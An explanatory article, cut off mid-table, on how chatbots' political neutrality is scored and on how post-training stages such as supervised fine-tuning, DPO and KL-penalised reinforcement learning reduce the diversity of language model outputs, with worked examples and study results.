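Gab's Arya, one of the two chatbots aimed at conservatives, gave conservative answers to almost every question, which Brookings takes as a sign of successful fine-tuning. But its answers differed across three attempts on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree". The other, Truth Social's chatbot, cited a handful of mostly conservative outlets but still scored as liberal on the Political Compass Test. Changing a chatbot's sources apparently does not have the same effect as changing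 its weights.

The most comparable scores for Google and Meta come from a competitor, Anthropic, which gave Gemini 97% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%, even though Llama had Meta's system prompt and Gemini had none. Each score covers a single version, so it can't show whether either company's models have become more neutral. Google has described a training method it tested on PaLM 2, but this is not evidence of how it trains Gemini.

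### The comparison that would isolate the training

All of these results compare one finished model with another, or test only one. Successive versions and rival companies' models can differ in data, size and system prompt, and some of those differences could raise a neutrality score by themselves. A more capable model may write a better essay for a side that a weaker model argues badly, and a model that follows instructions better will be more even-handed when told to be fair.

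Anthropic also notes that its scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it updates the evaluation, so the 95% from November 2025 and the 98.3% from September 2026 can't be read as a trend. The 94.9% for Mythos 5 is a better baseline because it comes from the same card and set-up as the 98.3%.

To find out what the political traits do, Anthropic could take one copy of Claude from just before it trains on them and continue in two ways. One branch would get the normal training. The other would get the same amount of training on the same data, but with the political traits swapped for unrelated ones, about curiosity for example. Anthropic would then test both branches with and without the system prompt, which gives four scores:

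| | No system prompt | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated traits | A | B |
| Political traits | C | D |

C minus A is the effect of training the model on the political traits, and B minus A is the effect of the prompt. D minus B is what the training adds for people who use Claude.ai. If D and B were equal, the training would add nothing to Claude.ai's score, though it could still matter to developers who use the model without Anthropic's prompt.

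All four scores need to come from the same judge, preferably one from another company, and a held-out test. Two training runs with identical settings can produce slightly different models, so an experimenter would have to repeat each branch, or at least measure how much identical runs differ, before giving much weight to a gap of one or two points.

Running part of post-training twice is expensive for a model of this size. A rougher test, which would cost little, is to put the 2,700 political prompts to snapshots from before and after character training. Anthropic says that it takes snapshots at various points in training. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which it already uses to test how well the model could run an influence campaign. In April, Anthropic said it was working with three outside organisations on a review that covers political conversations, and those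 organisations could run the test if they had access to the snapshots. If the model also went through other training between the two snapshots, the result would include its effects. But both snapshots would have the same pretraining and size, which may not be true of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

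## How is output diversity measured, and how much does post-training remove?

Measuring output diversity requires many answers to one prompt, whereas the companies' neutrality tests score each answer, or each pair of answers, once. Researchers have several ways of comparing answers to the same prompt, and a model can become more diverse by one measure while becoming less diverse by another.

### Four answers about rents

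Suppose a model answers the question about a rent cap four times, writing "Yes, a cap protects tenants" twice and "No, a cap deters builders" twice.

A simple measure divides the number of distinct words by the total number of words. The four answers contain 20 words, of which 8 are distinct, so they score 0.40. Researchers also count distinct sequences of two or more words, called n-grams. Both methods measure lexical diversity, and rewording alone can raise the scores. If the model replaces one "yes" answer with "Rent limits keep renters secure" and one "no" answer with "Price controls discourage new construction", the score for distinct words rises to 0.90, though the model still makes only two points.

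Measures of semantic diversity usually rely on an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between the lists over every pair of answers. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and close to 1 when they are unrelated. If two of four answers share one meaning and the other two share an unrelated one, a perfect embedding model would give a distance of 0 to the two matching pairs and 1 to the other four pairs, for an average of 0.67.

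Researchers measure contradiction separately from distance, using a classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, they subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. They then average the differences across all pairs and subtract the result from 1. Answers that all imply one another score 0, logically unrelated answers score 1, and a set with more contradiction than agreement scores above 1. The rent answers have two agreeing pairs and four contradictory ones, so they score 1.33.

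*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a measure that estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. It uses a table of the similarity between every two answers, including each answer's similarity of 1 to itself. Dividing the table by the number of answers makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy. In the rent example the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the score is 2. Four identical answers would score 1 and four unrelated ones would score 4.

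| Measure | Two identical pairs | The same two points, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct words | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Contradiction | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Vendi score | 2 | 2 |

A real embedding model may rate an answer for the cap and an answer against it as fairly similar, because both are about rent caps. If it gives them a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0, the mean distance falls to 0.13 and the Vendi score to 1.4, even though the answers are still on opposite sides. Low semantic diversity on a political question therefore doesn't prove that the answers agree.

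Mean pairwise distance also changes little when an already varied set becomes more varied. If sixteen answers make eight unrelated points, twice each, the mean distance is 0.93. If they make sixteen unrelated points, it rises only to 1, while the Vendi score doubles from 8 to 16.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 embedding-based measures on sets of text that differed in a known way, either in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They advise against using mean pairwise distance because it performed badly. The Vendi score ranked the sets correctly more reliably. The choice of embedding model also mattered. With two of the three semantic models they tried, mean pairwise distance was poor at detecting how many topics a set covered. Each set contained 10,000 Wikipedia sentences,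 so the results may not carry over to sixteen long answers to one prompt.

A newer measure, from *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026), uses a base model instead of embeddings. It records how hard the last answer is for the model to predict after reading the others. For example, a fourth essay in favour of a rent cap is easy to predict after three others. The measure averages over different orders of the answers, because any answer could come last. Random text would also be hard to predict, so the measure multiplies this average by a second number, which is higher when each answer is plausible on its own.

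This measure can in principle reflect any pattern that the reading model detects, including shared structure that an embedding might miss. In practice, it has so far been 4% to 21% less accurate than a measure based on sentence embeddings at distinguishing sets that people had written to be varied from sets written to be repetitive. In one artificial test with a small Qwen model as the reader, a set of scrambled answers scored higher than a set of coherent answers that covered three themes.

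### Olmo 3, stage by stage

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, published in April 2026, gives the most detailed account of where post-training reduces diversity. The study tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of Olmo 3, each with about 7 billion weights, on 15 tasks that included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt at the same temperature, and most tasks had 500 prompts.

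Apart from the base model itself, the checkpoints belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** models reason at length before they answer. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked examples written by two other models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources.
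- **RL-Zero** models skipped the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with different rewards for different versions.

The comparison includes only the Think models' final answers, not their reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks. Semantic diversity is measured as mean pairwise distance.

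| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Instruct's developers started with the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, when it had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and fine-tuned it again. This second round raised the figure to 62%. The −38% for Instruct in the table is therefore the net result of a large loss and a partial recovery, both caused by supervised fine-tuning. It does not show that the Instruct data reduces the base model's diversity less than the Think data does.

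DPO then removed far more diversity from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. The effect also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles, DPO cut Instruct's semantic diversity from 0.22 to 0.08. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity from 0.11 to 0.14, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.08.

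The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety partly because they had changed less, so their 93% is weaker evidence for skipping the other stages than it appears. They solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, about 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

One RL-Zero model is a partial exception. A later version, trained for longer on code, went from 1.6% to 66.5% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and its answers were about as varied overall as the base model's (0.44 compared with 0.41). Evidently, a model can get much better at a task without its answers becoming more alike on this measure. However, this model's correct programs were more alike than the base model's, so the remaining variety came largely from its mistakes.

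Reasoning before answering could itself make the sixteen answers converge, so the researchers gave the Think models an empty reasoning section to make them answer without reasoning. On most tasks this changed semantic diversity very little, which suggests that the loss is in the weights. The paper reports no recovery on any task, but its appendix shows that without reasoning, the final Think model's semantic diversity rose by 82% to 142% on the three summarization tasks. The summaries also became worse. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share that an LLM judge preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%.

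The shared temperature of 0.6 doesn't explain the losses either. The base model's semantic diversity was about 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended temperature of 1.0, so the shared setting left it with slightly less diversity to lose.

### More varied words, fewer stories

The clearest split between the measures came from WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for short stories. These are the scores of the base model and the final Think model:

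| Measure | Base | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic diversity (mean pairwise distance) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score, out of 16 | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.16 | 1.12 |

Post-training more than tripled the diversity of the stories when measured by distinct word sequences, but reduced it by 63% when measured by the mean distance between embeddings. By the Vendi score, sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as seven unrelated ones, and sixteen from Think were about as varied as two or three. The Vendi score doesn't independently confirm the fall in mean distance, because both measures use the same embeddings.

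The lexical measure corrects for length, since longer texts repeat more words. It compares the number of distinct sequences in a text with the number expected from random draws. A hundred random draws from a vocabulary of 100 words produce about 63 distinct words, so a 100-word text with 63 distinct words scores about 1, rather than the 0.63 it would score without the correction.

That correction does not separate repetition between stories from repetition within one. The measure pools all sixteen stories, so a base model that gets stuck repeating a sentence will score badly even if each story has a different plot. Base models are prone to such loops at low temperatures, which may account for some of the rise from 0.23 to 0.80. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36. On XSum, another set of news summaries, lexical diversity fell instead, from 0.67 to 0.59 in the Think line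 and to 0.48 in the Instruct line.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any claim that fine-tuning has made a model more diverse. If the evidence is a count of distinct words, the model may have only learned to tell the same story in new words. Embeddings can miss similarities too. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* finds that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and kinds of opening after training designed to preserve diversity.

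### Contested questions

Some of the largest losses were on prompts from PRISM, a dataset the researchers used to test whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics. Semantic diversity fell 78%, from 0.41 to 0.09, in both the Think and Instruct lines, and the Vendi score fell from 4.6 to 1.6.

The contradiction scores changed less, from 1.09 for the base model to 1.04 for Think and 0.95 for Instruct. The researchers treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model still makes conflicting claims, and conclude that Instruct has become more uniform in its stances as well as its phrasing. They say they cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different points of view or just incoherence.

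Scores this close to 1 are also hard to interpret, because a model that argues both sides of a question scores almost the same as one that never addresses the same point twice. Suppose sixteen answers split evenly for and against a rent cap, as the switching model's did in the first section. Of the 120 pairs, 64 contradict each other and 56 agree, which gives a score of 1.07. Sixteen answers on unrelated aspects of housing would score 1.00. The method also matches sentences by position, comparing the third sentence of one answer with the third of another, so two essays that make the same points in a different order can look unrelated.

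The diversity losses on PRISM also don't show which views disappeared. The semantic score would fall if a model settled on one side of every dispute, but it would also fall if the model stopped picking sides and gave the same balanced survey each time, which many people would consider an improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures the spread of a model's answers and distinguishes this from the range of perspectives in them, which it does not measure.

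### How much of the loss was wrong answers?

A model that makes many different mistakes will look diverse, so for tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured semantic diversity both over all sixteen answers and over only the correct ones.

On one set of geometry problems, the Instruct model's diversity was 0.097 lower than the base model's over all answers and 0.058 lower over correct answers. So about 60% of the loss remained among correct answers, and the rest came from the Instruct model making fewer or less varied mistakes.

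That share depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

For MBPP, a second programming test, the paper's text gives 38%, but the scores in its appendix imply more than 60% for both finished models. I would therefore treat its percentages for code with caution.

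The base model solved few HumanEval problems, so its correct answers come mostly from the easiest ones, which may leave little room for different solutions. If the averages cover only the problems each model solved at least twice, they compare the base model on easy problems with the finished models on nearly all of them, and could understate how much diversity post-training removes.

Varied attempts help when they can be combined or checked. On GSM8K, taking the most common of the base model's sixteen answers raised its accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its errors were scattered and the correct answer was usually the most common one. Think gained only 0.4 points from the same procedure, but its accuracy on a single attempt was already 93%, higher than the base model's with sixteen.

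Results on HumanEval weakly suggest that some variety is worth keeping in a capable model. Think solved 88% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 81% for Instruct. But given sixteen attempts, Instruct solved 98% and Think 96%. The test has only 164 problems, so Instruct's lead at sixteen attempts is about four problems.

### Is the base model's variety worth keeping?

Stories have no correct answers to filter by, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models each won 97.3% of the comparisons. Most RL-Zero models, which kept nearly all the base model's diversity, won about half.

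Some of the base model's variety probably came from failing to follow the prompt. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, observe that base models' outputs are often low quality or off topic. A story that strays from its prompt has an embedding far from those of the other fifteen, so it raises measured semantic diversity. Without a quality filter, there is no way to tell how much of the 63% loss on stories came from removing such outputs.

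The win rate is also limited because the judge sees only one story from each model, so it can't see that the better model tells much the same story every time. This repetition hardly matters to a person who wants one bedtime story, but it matters a great deal to a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask the model for help with the same assignment.

The intermediate checkpoints suggest that most of the improvement in quality came before the final drop in diversity. After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct already won 93% of comparisons with the base model, and its semantic diversity was 0.28. DPO and reinforcement learning raised the win rate by 4 points and lowered diversity to 0.20. These later stages may have improved the stories more than the 4-point gain suggests, because a model that already wins 93% of the time has little room to gain. Comparing the early and late Instruct models directly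 would show whether they did.

Human answers may be a better standard for judging diversity than a base model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-tuned models with people. They estimated how often two answers to the same question match, then divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On survey questions, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured how similar programs were instead of counting exact matches, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers and would become more human-like by losing some diversity.

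### Other models, and the role of the data

The Olmo 3 study covers one family of models at one size. Other work finds losses elsewhere, though with different measures.

Khoriaty and colleagues applied their prediction-based score to OLMo 2, an earlier model that also has 7 billion weights. On 150 general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the drop came from supervised fine-tuning. This supports the Olmo 3 result with a measure that doesn't depend on embeddings, but the two models share a developer and much of their training recipe.

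*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares human story endings with continuations of the same published stories by four 32-billion-weight OLMo checkpoints. One measure is how unevenly a story moves between topics from sentence to sentence. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model was 8% below the human level, the model after supervised fine-tuning was 15% below, and the final model was 22% below. This measures variation within a story, so it complements the comparison of sixteen answers.

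In both studies, the base model received plain text while the later checkpoints received a chat format, so the drop at supervised fine-tuning includes any effect of the change in format. Li and colleagues say this about their own results.

Springer and colleagues tested two other model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. They asked for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used an LLM to label features such as the genre, the location and the main character's name. These features varied less in the instruction-tuned models' stories than in the base models'. With increasing size, the base models' stories became more varied and the instruction-tuned models' stories became less varied, so the gap widened. Results from a 7-billion-weight Olmo may therefore understate the loss of diversity in much larger assistants.

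It is harder to say whether the training method or the training data causes the loss. An earlier study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), examined the diversity of a model's word-by-word predictions separately from that of its finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The Olmo 3 researchers attribute the loss more to the data than to the method, because the Think and Instruct lines used the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages. However, the lines also had different starting points. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune two copies of the base model with the same method and number of examples, one on examples from two models and the other on examples from many.

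Supervised fine-tuning may pull a model towards whatever variety its examples contain, which would explain two results that seem to conflict. Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning on instruction data, which is narrow, made a model's stories less varied. Skobelev and colleagues used more varied data, survey answers from thousands of people, and found that more examples brought a model's diversity closer to the human level, from above or below. Neither set of fine-tuning experiments used preference training, so they can't explain the 23% loss of diversity in Instruct at DPO.

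## Why does training on a reward narrow a model's outputs?

Post-training made Olmo 3's answers more alike, but measuring how much diversity was lost at each stage does not explain why. For training with a KL penalty, part of the explanation is mathematical, because the answer probabilities that score best are often much more lopsided than the ones the model started with.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

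A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. Training with a KL penalty aims to maximize the policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from a reference model. The divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to an answer. A larger β means a stronger penalty here, but a weaker one in Christian and colleagues' version of the formula.

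For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x,y), the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, imagine moving a sliver of probability from answer b to answer a. At the best policy no such move can raise the score, so r − β·log(π/π_ref) must have the same value for both answers. Rearranging gives the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

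Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The table shows the best policy when the reward favours A.

| Reward gap | β | Share of A | Chance that sixteen answers are all A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 60% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 92% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 99.6% | 93% |

In the second row, exp(0.1/0.05) is about 7.4, which raises the odds from 1.5 to about 11. If the reward favoured B instead, B would rise from 40% to 83%. A gap of only 0.02 in B's favour would make the two equally common. A carefully set reward can therefore also make a model's answers more varied.

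In the usual formulation, a gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer A in 52.5% of comparisons, so a nearly even split among raters can become a 92–8 split among answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse". If 60% of raters preferred A and the model started with an even split, a β of 1 would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split. With a β of 0.05, the best policy would give A 99.97% of the time.

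### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the objective itself produces collapse "by construction", whichever algorithm optimises it. A better algorithm only brings the model closer to the objective's lopsided target.

GX-Chen and colleagues identify two common settings in which training leaves a model with a narrow range of outputs. The first is a weak penalty, which is set by a low β. When β is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e^100, which in practice leaves a single answer. The second is a checker that gives every correct answer the same reward. If the usual proof of a theorem starts at 30% and an unusual one at 0.1%, the usual proof stays 300 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues point out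 that lowering β does not change this ratio.

"Collapse" is a strong word for the second case, because training removes the wrong answers but leaves the mix of correct ones unchanged. If the correct answers have little variety after training, they had little before it, and the objective didn't add any.

A popular alternative explanation is the direction of the KL divergence, but a flexible enough model could match the target in either direction, and the target would still be lopsided. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes supervised fine-tuning as minimising a forward KL, because the samples come from the data, and penalised reward training as minimising a reverse KL, because the samples come from the model. Forward KL is high when a model misses something in the data, while reverse KL is high when the model produces something that is rare in the target. Under reverse KL, a model that can't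 match the whole target therefore does better to cover one part of it well. GX-Chen and colleagues found that a forward-KL penalty has a different target, which can be just as concentrated. This is a reason to doubt the advice in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which includes switching to forward KL among the changes that might raise a model's final diversity.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which sounds like the opposite conclusion. It argues that the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model could produce. That is true, but in the last row of the table B's probability is only 0.4%, so a user would need more than 200 attempts on average to see it.

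### Training without a penalty

Many developers now leave the KL penalty out, and then the formula no longer applies. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when training simply maximises the average reward. If p is an answer's probability and a is its reward minus the current average, then

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

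Each answer's push includes its own probability, so when two answers earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets a larger push and its lead grows. Suppose a model gives two correct answers 30% and 20% of the time and is wrong the other 50%. According to this equation, when errors have fallen to 1%, the correct answers have probabilities of about 82% and 17%. The best policy under a KL penalty would keep their original ratio of three to two.

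Sinha and colleagues call complete collapse unavoidable with or without a KL penalty, which is too strong in both cases. The penalty adds a term to the objective that, when correct answers earn equal rewards, pulls the ratio of their probabilities back to its starting value. Without a penalty, the drift slows as errors disappear, because correct answers are then barely better than average, so a training run may well end before one answer has taken over.

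Real algorithms also work from small samples, which adds randomness. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO in a toy setting with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started equally likely, one got ahead by chance, and training then favoured it until it dominated. An answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of sixteen samples, so it gets almost no training signal and can't recover. In a grid task by Sinha and colleagues with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one of them, even though training included a bonus for randomness.

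These experiments qualify the claim that the algorithm doesn't matter. GX-Chen and colleagues' proof describes the model that training would produce if it reached the optimum, but an algorithm that samples sixteen answers at a time can lose a good answer before reaching it.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

When answers are equally good, the KL formula predicts no change in their ratio, so something has to break the tie. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that the raters do. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting pattern typicality bias and model it as

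r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α·log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, because a base model learns what typical text looks like. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already common. Suppose a base model tells three equally funny jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α is 0.05. If β is also 0.05, γ is 2. Squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 20% and 2%. If β is 0.0125, γ is 5 and the first joke reaches 97%. The effect is like lowering the sampling temperature, but training changes the model's weights.

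To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one standard deviation below.

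They also checked four more preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. That evidence is weaker, because the comparison doesn't control for correctness and a good answer may be more probable because it is good. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so not all of the bias comes from human psychology. Even in HelpSteer, raters may have been rewarding clarity, which can differ between two equally correct answers.

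The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.05, γ would be 12.4, enough to turn a 60–40 split into 99–1. For answers of 100 tokens, the right α is a hundredth as large, so γ is only 1.11, which turns 60–40 into 61–39. A γ of 1.11 matters more for long texts with very different probabilities. If one answer starts out a million times as likely as another, it becomes about five million times as likely. The HelpSteer result therefore supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of how much diversity it removes.

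### Narrow examples

Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and no raters, yet it often removes more diversity than any other training stage. Zhang and colleagues found this when they asked successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1 70B, to continue poems. Semantic diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the loss came before the model was trained on any preference data, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that typicality bias plays the central role. The bias could still help explain why DPO then roughly halved the remaining diversity.

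The narrowing at this stage most likely comes from the training examples. A model trained to imitate two similar teachers should end up about as varied as they are. The Olmo 3 researchers offer this explanation for the Think line. They also found that Think's diversity fell more on easy tasks with one dominant method. After supervised fine-tuning, Think kept 36% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems and 54% on harder geometry problems.

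Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model's chance of giving two matching answers differs from the target's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from target to model. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances can differ by at most 10 percentage points. In supervised fine-tuning, more examples can reduce this divergence and so fix a lack of diversity, provided the examples are varied. More preference data can't fix it in reward training, because the optimal model is skewed toward some answers even when the reward is estimated perfectly.

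With limited data, a model may not match the mix in its examples. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirmed the narrowing across several models. It attributed the narrowing to training that neglects rare patterns in the examples and to the model losing some of what it learned earlier. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) fine-tuned a model on teachers' feedback on essays and found one clear mismatch, with questions appearing in 27% of the human comments and 41.5% of the model's.

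### Pushing down rejected answers

DPO has the same optimum as penalised reward training, so the effects of reward gaps and typicality bias apply to it too. It can also narrow a model by lowering the scores of rejected answers. When an answer's score falls, the softmax function moves its lost probability to other answers, and most of it goes to the answer that was already the most likely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

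The table shows one large training step that pushes down answer D and does nothing else.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% |
| B | 25% | 21% |
| C | 10% | 7% |
| D (rejected) | 5% | 1% |

The step raises the score of every answer except D in proportion to that answer's current probability. A's score rises most, so A gains probability while B and C lose it along with D, even though nobody rejected B or C.

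Real DPO also pushes the accepted answer up, but that push can be much weaker. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the accepted answer has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 2%, and the push down on the rejected answer is five times as strong as the push up on the accepted one. Ren and Sutherland found that during DPO on answers written in advance, all the answers they tracked became less likely, including the accepted ones. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing answers down is often useful and does harm mainly when those answers are already very unlikely.

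However, DPO does not always narrow a model's outputs. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, DPO reduced the overlap in wording between a model's outputs by 10.9% and their similarity in meaning by 16.0%. The training pairs contrasted human writing with the model's own, so the rejected answers often reflected the model's habits. The effect of DPO evidently depends on which answers the trainer rejects.

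### Which causes fit the evidence?

No single cause covers every stage. The table lists where each one can act and an experiment that would isolate it.

| Cause | Where it can act | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gaps under a weak penalty | Penalised reward training, DPO | Repeat one run with several values of β |
| A head start or chance lead | Reward training without a penalty | Vary the number of answers per group |
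| Raters' taste for the familiar | DPO and reward models trained on ratings | Balance the pairs so that neither side is more typical |
| Narrow examples | Supervised fine-tuning | Use equal numbers of examples from one teacher and from many |
| Pushing down rejected answers | DPO | Train with and without the rejected answers |

The experiment with β tests the most exact prediction, which is that the log odds between two answers should rise linearly with 1/β, with a slope equal to the reward gap. If diversity fell by the same amount at every β, the formula would not be the explanation. For typicality bias, the remaining step is to train on balanced pairs and measure how much more diversity the model keeps. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the bias in reward models to future work.

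Olmo 3's RL-Zero models provide a partial test of reward training by itself. They had no KL penalty but kept 93% of the base model's diversity. If maximising reward quickly led to collapse, they should have lost far more. The type of reward mattered somewhat. Models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99%, while those rewarded for code that passes tests kept 88%, although the version trained longest on code did not lose diversity overall. The one much larger effect was on school mathematics in the Instruct line, where reward training removed 37% of the base model's diversity. A single correct method can dominate in school mathematics, so the averages over 15 tasks may hide the narrowing that the theory predicts for rewarded tasks.

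The Olmo 3 paper suggests that leaving out the penalty helped the Think model recover a little diversity in its last stage. The formula seems to imply the reverse, since a weaker penalty gives a more lopsided optimum. Both can be true, because a penalty keeps the model close to its reference, which protects diversity if the reference is varied. Think had lost most of its variety by that stage, so a penalty would have kept it close to an already narrow model.

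Even the experiment with one teacher and many would not fully separate the effects of imitation from those of reward. One of Think's two teachers was DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained it with reinforcement learning. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a web commentary, says more generally that models without preference training still pick up ChatGPT's sameness from the ChatGPT text in their data. Some of the diversity loss seen at the supervised stage may therefore come from another developer's reward training of the teacher. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on examples a teacher wrote before its reward training, and another copy on the same number it wrote afterward.

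## Can training restore diversity, and does it do better than a prompt?

If trainers know what narrows a model's answers, they can try to change that cause, whether it is the reward, the examples or the way the model learns from them. Most attempts try to keep an existing model's answers varied while it learns something new. Restoring variety that an assistant has already lost is harder, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

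### A reward for being different

Ordinary GRPO ignores whether the answers in a group resemble one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) included diversity in the reward in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Their method, Darling, has the model write eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides whether each pair means the same thing. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. Darling multiplies this score by a quality score from a reward model.

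Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two of them make the same pun on "bug" and the other two are unrelated. Each pun differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity score is 2/3. The quality scores below are invented. The last two columns show how far each joke's score is above or below the group's average, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that joke.

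| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Push, quality alone | Push, Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bug" pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Same pun, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Different and good | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Different and weak | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Training on quality alone would make the pun more likely and the good joke that differs from it less likely. Darling makes that good joke more likely, and still makes a joke less likely if it is different but not good. The penalty for repetition grows with the number of matching answers. In a group of eight, two matching answers each keep 6/7 of their quality score, while seven matching answers each keep only 1/7.

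Li and colleagues applied Darling to two already post-trained Llama models, using 10,000 prompts from real users. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, and on NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers to one prompt differ in meaning.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
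| | GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
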